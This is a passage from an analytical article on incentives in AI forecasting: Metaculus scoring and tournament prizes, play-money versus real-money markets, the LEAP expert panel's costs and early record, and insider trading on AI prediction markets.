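A limited balance also has a drawback, because each bet ties up play money that a trader could use elsewhere. In February 2022, Manifold traders gave a professional wrestler with no political experience a 9% chance of becoming the next US president. The blogger Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considered correcting this. Betting 1,000 mana, a new user's entire allowance, would have pushed the price down only to 2%, and he would have waited two and a half years for a profit of 35 mana. Nobody with better uses for 1,000 mana would take that bet, so the price stayed implausibly high.

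Alexander proposed that Manifold give every user an interest-free loan of 10 mana per question, for use on that question alone. He estimated that if all of the site's roughly 200 users had borrowed 10 mana to bet against the wrestler, the price would have fallen to about 1%. The loans would need safeguards, since borrowers could immediately sell their positions and bet the proceeds on questions that resolve sooner.

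### Keeping score on Metaculus

Reputation scoring doesn't have this problem, because stating a probability uses nothing up. A Metaculus forecaster can give the wrestler a 0.1% chance and move on to the next question.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two scores, both based on the logarithmic rule. The Baseline score is absolute, meaning that it depends only on the forecast and the outcome. With *f* again as the probability given to the actual outcome, the formula for a yes/no question works out as:

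Baseline score = 100 × (ln *f* − ln 0.5) ÷ ln 2

A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and complete confidence in the right answer would score 100. The Peer score is relative, because it compares the forecaster with everyone else who answered the question:

Peer score = 100 × (ln *f* − the average of the other forecasters' ln *f*)

Suppose that three people forecast whether a laboratory will release a model by June, and give it 90%, 70% and 50%:

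| Forecast | Baseline, if released | Baseline, if not | Peer, if released | Peer, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +42 | −135 |
| 70% | +49 | −74 | +4 | +29 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −46 | +106 |

The Peer scores in each column add up to zero, as winnings and losses do in a bet. But nobody had to find a counterparty, and the third forecaster could earn 106 points by being less wrong than the others.

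The Baseline and Peer scores reward different habits. A forecaster can collect many Baseline points by answering easy questions. Giving a 99.9% chance that the sun will rise tomorrow gets nearly 100 Baseline points, but a Peer score of zero, because everyone else gives the same forecast. An earlier Metaculus points system, which mixed the two ideas, was notorious for rewarding people simply for answering many questions. Alexander imagined Susan, who researches one question for an hour, and Randy, who spends ten seconds on each of 360 questions. A very good answer received about four times as many points as a lazy one, so Randy would finish with about 90 times Susan's points.

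Metaculus replaced that system in late 2023 and now has separate rankings for Baseline and Peer scores. It defends the Baseline ranking as one where people can reliably improve their position with time, effort and skill. Randy would still do well there if his hunches beat a coin toss. The Peer ranking better shows whether someone knows more than other forecasters.

Metaculus also rewards people for forecasting early and updating when there is news. It averages each score over the whole life of a question, and a forecast stands until its author changes it. The time before a person's first forecast counts as zero.

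A less obvious rule covers questions that can end early, such as whether an AI system will pass some test before 2030. If one passes in 2027, everybody scores zero for the remaining years. Only a "yes" can end the question early, so without this rule forecasters could gain by claiming near-certainty at the start and lowering their forecasts later, when a "no" became possible. The rule also leaves people who were right with disappointingly small scores.

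Metaculus then combines the forecasts by taking their median, with more weight on recent ones. If the three forecasts above are equally recent, the median is 70%. If the third person changes 50% to 1%, the median stays at 70%, whereas the mean would fall to 54%. A single erratic forecaster or manipulator therefore has little effect, however rich. But this median weights forecasts only by how recent they are, so a brilliant forecaster has no more influence than a beginner who answered on the same day. In a play-money market, the brilliant forecaster would have a bigger balance and so more influence.

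The median is also easy to copy, and it beats most individuals, so copying it is a decent way to score well without doing any research. Many tournament questions therefore open with the median hidden.

In 2022, Alexander, a well-known blogger and Metaculus user, complained that these systems did not produce a reputation at all. Nobody had ever asked for his score before deciding whether to trust him. A good record has since become more useful, at least within Metaculus, which hires Pro Forecasters from the top of its rankings. Candidates need at least 75 scored questions and a history of explaining their forecasts clearly. The prospect of paid work gives some forecasters a reason to maintain a good record, though most Metaculus users will never be hired.

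### Sharing out prize money

Many organisers add cash prizes to encourage effort, but a badly designed prize can undo the scoring rule's incentive to report honestly. Suppose a contest has one question, ten entrants and a $1,000 prize for the best score. All ten believe the event has a 70% chance, and nine report 70%. If the tenth does the same, everyone ties and gets $100. If she reports 71% instead, she wins outright whenever the event happens, so her expected prize is $700.

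Her rivals can work this out too. Each wants to report slightly more than the rest, which drives the reports towards 100%. Eventually somebody notices that reporting 1% would give them a 30% chance of winning the whole $1,000. Readers of the final forecasts would learn very little about what the entrants believe.

Now suppose the organiser pays each entrant $100, plus 25 cents for every Peer point above zero or minus 25 cents for every point below. Peer scores sum to zero, so the total payout is still $1,000.

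| Tenth entrant's report | Expected prize if first place takes all | Expected prize with proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $100 | $100 |
| 71% | $700 | Just under $100 |
| 90% | $700 | $96 |
| 99% | $700 | $81 |

With proportional shares, a report of 99% pays $109 if the event happens and $15 if it doesn't. The forecaster does best by reporting the probability she actually believes.

Real tournaments reduce this problem by having more than one question. Nuño Sempere and a co-author point out that prizes for the top few forecasters distort forecasts most when there are few questions. Someone who always exaggerates will usually be wrong often enough to lose over a hundred questions, but if there are only five, one of the exaggerators will probably get lucky and win.

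Purely proportional prizes encourage honest forecasts but give the best forecaster little reward. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* reports that when Metaculus applied them to its past tournaments, everyone got a very small part of the pool. Metaculus therefore now adds up each forecaster's Peer scores, squares the total, and divides the pool in proportion to the squares. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing.

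On the same past tournaments, this rule would have given the winner an average of 21% of the pool and the top ten 73% between them. The previous rule gave the winner 41% and the top ten 61%, so the change moved money from first place to the next nine. Squaring also penalises latecomers, since a forecaster who joins halfway through and earns half as many points gets a quarter of the prize.

Metaculus considered squaring Baseline scores instead, but adding a few easy questions would then have changed the prizes. Sylvain gives the example of a forecaster with 1,200 Baseline points after 30 questions. Five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow would add 500 points and double the forecaster's squared total without demonstrating any skill.

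Squaring brings back some of the reward for gambling. Suppose a forecaster expects to finish with 200 points and can take a gamble with equal odds of leaving her with 100 or 300. Her expected total stays the same, but the expected square rises by 25%, from 40,000 to 50,000. If she expected to finish with 2,000 points, the same 100-point gamble would raise the expected square by only 0.25%, which would hardly make up for the points that exaggeration loses on average. Metaculus accordingly claims only that the rule is "essentially proper" in tournaments with enough independent questions. A minimum prize of $50, which applies to tournaments ending after June 1, 2025, gives forecasters near that threshold another small reason to gamble.

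### Play money against real money

The best-known comparison of the two began with a bet. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, recalls that he was running NewsFutures in 2003 when he challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to show that real money produced better forecasts. The stakes were a bottle of French wine against a Californian one, and Servan-Schreiber won. He now runs Hypermind, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. The table sets his two comparisons beside the one on films, by Gruca and colleagues:

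| Comparison | What it covered | Error with play money | Error with real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsFutures and TradeSports, 2003 | The same 208 football games | 0.436 | 0.439 |
| Hollywood Stock Exchange and Iowa market, 1998–2007 | The same 19 films | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Hypermind, Polymarket and Kalshi, 2014–2026 | Different questions | 0.119 | 0.155 and 0.151 |

The rows use different measures of error, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

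For the football comparison, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used the last price on each exchange before noon on game day. They measured error as the average probability traders gave to the losing team. About 100 people traded a typical game on NewsFutures, while TradeSports averaged $7,530 in bets per contract. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures was 11th and TradeSports was 12th.

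Both exchanges performed impressively, but the comparison cannot rule out a small advantage for either. The difference in error was 0.003 with a standard error of 0.016, so real money could have been better by two percentage points without the test detecting it. NewsFutures also offered some financial incentive, since the players with the most play money could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

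The film comparison is weaker evidence for play money than it looks. Gruca and colleagues compared the two exchanges' forecasts of each film's four-week takings, made the night before it opened. The gap in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067), and two films, *Tears of the Sun* and *The Fountain*, account for about two-thirds of it. Iowa traders gave an 87% chance that *Tears of the Sun* would take more than $60 million, and it took $41 million.

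The Iowa market was also a weak example of a real-money market. Only people with an academic affiliation could trade, and in about half of the markets all the traders were business students using $5 or $10 that their instructors had given them. Some of them may not have felt that the money was their own.

Hypermind (2026), the company's study of its own product, is much larger. It covers 1,141 markets and 981,180 trades over 12 years, during which the company paid €72,000 in prizes. When Hypermind grouped trades by price in steps of five percentage points, the average gap between the price and how often the events happened was only about one point.

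The comparison with Polymarket and Kalshi is less reliable because the exchanges rarely listed the same questions. Hypermind took scores for 259 Polymarket and 183 Kalshi markets from an independent project and adjusted them to match its own mix of subjects. Without that adjustment, the scores would have been 0.165 for Polymarket and 0.199 for Kalshi. The remaining gap could still come from one set of questions being easier. Hypermind also averaged its own error over each market's whole life, while the independent project measured error on the other two exchanges at each market's midpoint. Hypermind concludes only that its accuracy is in the same range.

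Servan-Schreiber's article goes further, reporting that Hypermind's forecasts for four political upsets in 2016 and 2017 were on average 16% better than those of PredictIt and 17% better than those of Betfair, both real-money markets. Four events are weak evidence, especially since he presumably chose them knowing the results.

According to Gruca and colleagues, Rosenbloom and Notz got a different result. They found no difference between play money and real money on team sports, but real money was better at predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall each day, and did better on a small group of other events that included tennis, golf and politics. One of their explanations was that bookmakers publish odds on team sports, so play-money traders can look up a good forecast.

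None of these studies gives a separate result for AI questions. Newspapers cover football and cinema daily, and millions of people follow them for pleasure, so traders in those markets are well informed whether or not anyone pays them. The argument for real money is strongest where useful information takes tedious work to find, as it often does with AI. Results from 208 football games don't show that people would do work such as counting chip deliveries without pay.

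### A tournament on AI and jobs

Metaculus' labour automation tournament mixes several of these incentives. According to the announcement, *Labor Automation Tournament*, it has 93 questions on subjects such as how many software developers the United States will employ in 2035. Anyone can enter, and five Pro Forecasters are paid to answer the questions and must publish their reasoning.

The organisers split the $35,000 in prizes three ways:

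| Prize | Amount | When winners get it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and quantity of comments | $5,000 | By November 2026 |
| Accuracy on questions that close by the end of 2030 | $10,000 | 2031 |
| Accuracy on questions that resolve after 2031 | $20,000 | 2036 |

The comment prize cleverly avoids the wait, since judges can assess an argument long before anyone knows whether its conclusion was right, but it rewards people for sounding sensible. The accuracy prizes don't have that problem, but $20,000 paid in 2036 is worth only about $12,300 today at an interest rate of 5%. If the winner's share matches the 21% average from past tournaments, the winner of the long-term contest will receive about $4,200, ten years after doing the work.

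*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* dismisses Metaculus' labour contests as having few participants and small incentives. On October 18, 2026, half of the 93 questions had 35 or fewer active forecasters. The accuracy prizes come to about $320 per question, which is small for a forecast of an entire occupation's prospects. The Metaculus employee who replied to the essay pointed out that the five Pros come from the top 0.2% of the site's community. They would also make up more than a fifth of the 23 forecasters on the questions with the fewest forecasters.

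A real-money market would probably not achieve more with the same budget. If a sponsor risked $320 on a yes/no version of each question under Hanson's rule, a trader who correctly moved the price from 50% to 80% could expect to make about $90, but she would have to leave more than $400 in the market, in some cases until the mid-2030s. Tournament entrants put up no money and can answer all 93 questions.

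The tournament's forecasts so far differ from the official ones. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 3% over the next decade. The forecasters' median for 2035 is a fall of 3.3%, with a middle range from a fall of 12.8% to a rise of 3.5%. The Pros' published reasoning partly explains that spread. In Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, Ľuboš Saloky forecasts a fall of about 11% because he expects AI to benefit the owners of capital at workers' expense. Patrick Molgaard expects slower change, noting that employment in photographic processing took five years to halve even after technology had made the work nearly obsolete.

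Because adding a question costs so little, the organisers could also ask what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. Under that condition, the median forecast for 2035 is a fall of only 0.8%, which suggests that the forecasters attribute most of the expected decline to further progress in AI. The gap between the two medians is only approximate because they come from different groups: 53 people answered the main question and 40 answered the conditional one. Metaculus plans to repeat the comparison, probably with the Pros alone.

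## The case for paid expert panels

The organiser of a paid expert panel chooses the forecasters, whereas markets and tournaments get forecasts from whoever turns up. Because the experts are paid to answer, the sponsor can ask about subjects that attract no traders or that no exchange would list. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, describes a round of questions about losses from cybercrime, the decline of democracy in large economies, and catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population.

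The sponsor of a panel also chooses whose opinions to collect. A labour minister can't tell from a market price what economists think, or whether they disagree with the people who build AI.

### Who sits on LEAP

The main example for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. They get five or six questions about once a month, and the institute plans to continue the panel for at least three years.

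Two other groups answer the same questions. One is a group of 60 superforecasters, most of whom were in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA. The other is about 1,400 members of the American public, mostly people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier projects. The organisers compare each group's median forecast. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Superforecasters were usually close to the experts but expected slightly less progress.

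Experts who are invited may not take part. Only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals invited (3.5%) completed a survey, compared with 11% of the policy researchers. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the original invitees but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI risk, made up 14% of the original invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, which barely changes the results. But weighting can't correct the results if the laboratory staff who declined think differently from those who accepted.

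Some panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information. This is proper, but the panel loses the forecasts that Brodey hoped an $8,000 profit would draw out.

### What a price leaves out

LEAP often asks panellists for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile instead of a single number, as in its question about the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. A panellist whose 25th percentile is 9% believes there is a one-in-four chance that the true share will be lower.

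A series of market contracts could produce a similar distribution, but it could not show where the spread comes from. Perhaps every trader is unsure, or perhaps each is confident and they disagree. With individual answers, the organiser can separate the two:

total variance = average variance within each forecaster's answer + variance between the forecasters' averages

For working hours in 2030, 53% of the variance came from experts' own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between them. Across all such questions, the figures were 49% and 51%. Knowing this split is useful because a sponsor can investigate a disagreement by asking both sides for their evidence, but there may be little anyone can do about uncertainty that all the experts share.

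The median can also hide wide disagreement. Experts gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. A market price of 60 cents would not have shown that spread.

Panellists must also explain each forecast. They wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys, and some of their reasons are more informative than the numbers. In the fourth survey, forecasters who gave similar figures for data-centre construction and company valuations explained them very differently. Some saw a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without extra staff.

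Panels can handle conditional questions too. In a separate study of AI and biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about thirteen scenarios for what language models might be able to do. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain capabilities. Markets rarely offer such questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, partly because they have to refund everyone if the condition isn't met and partly because sport attracts more customers. Panel organisers also can't score a forecast if its condition is never met.

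Because LEAP keeps the same members, it can also show whether people have changed their minds, whereas a market price may move only because different people have started trading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave to the same question nine months apart. They predicted how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale of technologies, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

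### What panellists earn

LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or $166.67 per survey. Superforecasters get half that, and members of the public get $8 per survey. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and earns about $227 an hour. The median superforecaster spends 90 minutes and earns about $56 an hour.

Some of the pay also depends on accuracy. Murphy and colleagues say that LEAP awards prizes based on proper scoring rules, but their account of the scoring does not give the size of the prizes or the number of winners, and they leave the full method of calculating the prizes to later updates. They acknowledge that large prizes for the top few could encourage exaggerated forecasts.

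LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier rule. Percentiles need a different rule. If *q* is the panellist's figure for percentile *p* (written as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) and *x* is the outcome, then:

penalty = *p* × (*x* − *q*) if the outcome is above the forecast

penalty = (1 − *p*) × (*q* − *x*) if it is below

Suppose a panellist's true 25th percentile for a benchmark score is 60 and she considers reporting 61. She has a 75% chance of gaining 0.25 points because the outcome is higher, and a 25% chance of losing 0.75 points because it is lower. Her expected gain and expected loss are both about 0.19 points, so the change doesn't help her on average. If she reported 70, the outcome would be less likely to exceed her report, and she would expect to lose points.

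LEAP also gives prizes for written explanations. Human judges and language models choose the winners using secret criteria. These prizes have the same strength and weakness as Metaculus' prize for comments.

The Social Science Prediction Platform, where people forecast the results of research studies, is more open about its bonus. According to its *About the Forecasting Panel*, panellists get $200 for each six months in which they answer at least 80% of the surveys, usually covering 15 to 25 projects. After a year, the more accurate half get another $300. A panellist who receives all three payments therefore earns $700, of which 43% depends on accuracy.

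A bonus for finishing in the top half is simple, but it mainly motivates panellists near the middle. A panellist comfortably in the top half gains nothing by becoming more accurate, and one far behind may give up. Somebody just below the cutoff might improve their chance of the bonus by gambling on a few unusual forecasts.

### What a question costs

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public who answered LEAP's second survey. The table estimates the fees for a survey with that turnout and five questions:

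| Group | People | Fee per survey | Total fees | Fees per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 277 | $166.67 | $46,170 | $9,230 |
| Superforecasters | 58 | $83.33 | $4,830 | $970 |
| Public | 1,022 | $8 | $8,180 | $1,640 |
| All | 1,357 | | $59,180 | $11,840 |

With six questions per survey, the cost would fall to about $9,900 per question. Twelve of these surveys a year would cost around $710,000. These figures exclude prizes, recruitment and the staff who write the questions and read the answers.

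That is expensive next to the roughly $320 per question that Metaculus' labour tournament offers in accuracy prizes. Under Hanson's rule, $11,840 could cover the maximum loss on a yes/no contract that offered a trader about $3,300 for correctly moving the price from 50% to 80%, and the market's sponsor might get much of that money back. But a panel's sponsor can be certain that hundreds of suitable people will answer, even on questions that no trader would bet on.

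A panel of 30 experts paid at the same rate would be much cheaper, at $1,000 per question. On the Millennium Prize question, where the middle half of experts ranged from 30% to 81%, the standard error of the median would be roughly nine percentage points with 30 experts and three with 277. These estimates assume the experts are a random sample with opinions spread evenly over that range. The larger panel is worth paying for if the sponsor wants to compare economists with computer scientists, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

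AI forecasters may soon undercut all of these prices. Astral Codex Ten says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, and argues that specialised AI systems now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, broadly agrees. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from the institute's own test of forecasting ability. The institute has also launched a dashboard of AI-generated risk forecasts that updates weekly, and its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* calls automated forecasting a promising supplement to asking people. Human panels probably keep an advantage on conditional questions for now, since the institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on those than on ordinary ones.

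### LEAP's early record

LEAP is still new, but some of its forecasts already look bad. The table includes several comparisons from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). Benjamin Todd writes about AI and is a member of the panel.

| Question | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
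| Best score on FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The first row concerns a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey run from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% almost immediately, five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

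The experts' error was probably less serious than it sounds. The benchmark's organisers keep changing the problems, and GPT-5.2's score came from the set for the third quarter of 2025. Models may score lower on later sets, although the forecasting question will still resolve at 33% or more. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. When the survey opened, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' 14% meant they expected about two to be solved. Their forecast was still too low, and Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

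METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the longest tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert forecast a record of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months to go. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

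This episode also shows how quickly a panel's answers become outdated. A trader could have reacted to METR's announcement within minutes, but LEAP repeats most of its recurring questions only once a year.

The early record is somewhat biased against the panel. A forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can turn out to be too low at any time, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Still, AI passed the 2030 FrontierMath forecast in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in the institute's 2022 tournament.

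Todd describes two errors in his own forecasts. AI had improved faster since 2024, but he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts improved.

The organisers may have caused some of the error on AI at work. They showed every panellist a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, taken from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Panellists who trusted the starting figure would all have started too low. In a market, traders might have looked up different figures, and anyone who found a better one could have profited from it.

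### Do panellists have anything at stake?

LEAP pays experts $166.67 per survey even if their forecasts are wrong, whereas a trader who is wrong loses money. An expert who rushes through a survey in 16 minutes earns $625 an hour. LEAP removes people for low effort only if they average both less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per explanation. After three surveys, it had removed two experts and 35 members of the public. That might mean almost everyone works hard, or that the test is easy to pass.

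The typical expert certainly does more than the minimum, but 44 minutes for five or six questions leaves at most nine minutes each, including the written explanation. That is too little time for much original research. Todd describes his LEAP forecasts as "formal (if rushed)".

Accuracy bonuses ought to help, and Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid under proper scoring rules forecast more accurately than those who weren't. But the size of the bonus presumably matters. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, a panellist who answers 32 projects in a year and spends an extra hour on each can gain at most $300, or about $9 an hour. LEAP's prizes may be more generous, but without the amounts we can't tell whether they would persuade a busy professor to spend another hour.

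Reputation seems to motivate superforecasters more than it motivates experts. Superforecasters spend twice as long on each survey for half the money, and 47% of their explanations exceed 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. They earned their title through accuracy, so they have a reputation to protect, although they may simply enjoy forecasting. A computer scientist's reputation depends on research, and a bad forecast of data-centre capacity won't damage it. Most readers couldn't easily connect the forecast with the scientist anyway, because the institute quotes explanations without names in its summaries. The Social Science Prediction Platform also hides names on its accuracy leaderboard by default.

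Some panellists publish their forecasts under their own names. Todd published his misses, including the 7% chance he had given AI of solving a major open mathematics problem by December 2027. But this was voluntary, and panellists with worse records can keep them private.

Publishing reasons and methods probably disciplines the organisers more than the panellists. Good Judgment, a company that certifies superforecasters, complained that the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of one survey had made superforecasters sound too bullish about AI's forecasting ability, and used the institute's own full report to argue the point in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Outside readers also found an error in how the institute had described a question about scenarios for AI progress, and the institute corrected it, according to an update below its *Introducing LEAP*. The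 institute itself dropped a question about AI in schools after finding that panellists had interpreted it in opposite ways, a problem it might never have noticed from a market price alone.

The objection is largely right about LEAP's experts, but it is less clear that higher stakes would have fixed their forecasts. Superforecasters put in more time and had more reason to care, yet Todd finds that they and the public underestimated AI the most. They seem mainly to have misjudged whether a fast trend would continue, and another hour's work might not have changed that. But superforecasters differ from experts in many ways besides their incentives, so the comparison can't show whether higher stakes would have helped.

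LEAP could test whether accuracy payments improve forecasts by randomly choosing half of its experts to receive $1,000 a year plus an average of $1,000 in accuracy payments, while the rest kept the flat $2,000. Both groups would answer the same short-term questions, and the total fees would be about the same. If the first group's forecasts were no more accurate after a year, sponsors could worry less about stakes and spend the money on choosing better panellists.

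## Which design suits questions about model releases and benchmarks

If higher stakes improve forecasts at all, they should do so on questions that resolve within months. Someone who correctly predicts the date of a model release collects the winnings soon afterwards, so opportunity cost barely matters. But the people who know most about the date work for the laboratory, which forbids them to trade on it. The remaining traders are outsiders who piece together public clues and insiders who break the rules. If the insiders account for most of a market's accuracy, the winnings are mainly paying for leaked information.

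### What people can trade

People on Polymarket and Kalshi bet on when AI companies will release products, which company will have the best model on a given date, and what will happen to the companies themselves. Past contracts covered the release dates of GPT-5 and OpenAI's web browser, and whether Sam Altman would remain OpenAI's chief executive.

AI markets attract small sums by the standards of these exchanges. Dan Schwarz, who runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, found a few dozen of them for his article in Asterisk. Up to March 8, 2026, people had traded $25 million on which lab would have the top model on a given date. A possible US ban on TikTok alone drew $145 million. AI trading has probably grown since, because the contract on Anthropic's share listing had reached $6 million by late October.

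Kalshi's series "Best AIs this week?" uses the rankings on Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Schwarz objects that a week is too short for the answer to affect anyone's choice of supplier or regulation, and that AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure because it counts votes instead of scoring models on objective tasks.

Kalshi has a good reason to use Arena's ranking, since an exchange needs one that appears on time and that anyone can look up. But a trader who expects voters to prefer the more charming model should buy its shares even if she thinks it is worse at every task. The price is a forecast of the vote, so a firm choosing a model to write its software shouldn't rely on it.

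### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

Schwarz also tested whether heavily traded markets are more accurate. He started with about 194,000 markets, including everything on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 1, 2024 to March 8, 2026 and a sample of older Kalshi markets. He removed categories such as sport, cryptocurrency and entertainment, which left 13,500. His company's software then selected the ones whose answers might be useful to somebody, such as those about a policy or a war. The final sample had 6,797 markets, of which 5,703 had resolved.

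He took each market's price at 90, 30 and 7 days before it settled, if it had been open that long, and measured the error with the Brier score and with calibration error, which is small if events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Because some subjects are harder to forecast than others, he compared similar markets on the same exchange.

Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading tended to be more accurate on both exchanges. Schwarz found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. He suggests that the busiest short markets may cover entertaining subjects that attract poorly informed traders, or reflect very large bets by a few people.

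A simpler possible explanation is that most of the relevant news is already public a week before a deadline, so extra money can't improve the forecasts much. The result for long markets also doesn't prove that trading *caused* the accuracy. Newspapers cover popular subjects more thoroughly, which could both attract traders and improve their forecasts.

The study has no separate result for AI, but it suggests that a sponsor should put money into contracts that open well before their deadlines, such as one listed in January on a model release by December, rather than contracts on weekly rankings. Higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy among the contracts that opened early.

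Growth alone has not made the useful markets better. Their median volume fell from $81,000 around the 2024 US election to $42,000 in early 2026, and their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. Dry statistical questions have attracted especially little trade. Kalshi's weekly contracts on COVID cases and vaccinations averaged only $8,000 each, and traders in one put a 3% chance on a German case count that the Omicron variant soon produced. A contract on a technical benchmark could easily have the same problem.

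Schwarz sells AI-generated forecasts, so he has an interest in finding fault with markets. He is also a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, built Google's current internal prediction market, and calls himself an optimist about the idea.

### Employees who already know

In February 2026, OpenAI became the first large technology company confirmed to have fired someone over prediction-market trades. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes WIRED, the 77 positions that Unusual Whales flagged date back to March 2023 and concern product releases and Altman's job. Unusual Whales looked for new accounts with little trading history and unusually large bets.

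In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after the board removed Altman in November 2023, another new wallet bet on his return, made more than $16,000, and never traded again.

This looks suspicious, but we don't know how many new wallets made large bets on the wrong outcome. New wallets appear on Polymarket every day, and some will win by luck. Without counting the losers, we can't work out how unlikely the winners' record was.

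The bets placed before GPT-5.2's release also show that it can be hard to tell inside information from good forecasting. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. An employee could have placed those bets, but so could a careful outsider who had noticed signs of a launch.

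Prosecutors have a much more detailed case against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, although the bets concerned Google's list of the most searched-for people of 2025, not AI models. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes allegations that Spagnuolo first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then switched to the singer D4vd when internal data showed him in the lead. The account, AlphaRaccoon, made more than $1.2 million. The Justice Department alleges that the internal tool carried a banner with "Google Confidential" in red. Google told reporters that all its employees had access to the tool, so many people could have placed the same bets.

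The case had not reached trial by September 2026, when Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss it. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they argued that the bets were ordinary gambling outside commodities law, that the United States has no authority over an Italian in Zurich who bets on a foreign platform, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google.

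### What US law forbids

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, treats prediction-market contracts as derivatives. Chepkova (2026), in *CFTC Says Prediction Markets Are Derivatives, Not Gambling*, reports its view that insider-trading law therefore applies to them. The law allows traders to know more than others. According to Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026), enforcement has depended on misappropriation, the use of confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it. An OpenAI engineer who reads a release date in an internal message owes such a duty, but a trader who infers the date from public software updates doesn't.

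Lawyers disagree about how far the CFTC's power over prediction markets extends. The agency relies on Rule 180.1, which it adopted in 2011 and modeled on a stock market rule. De Silva (2026), in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*, disputes that the rule can police these markets.

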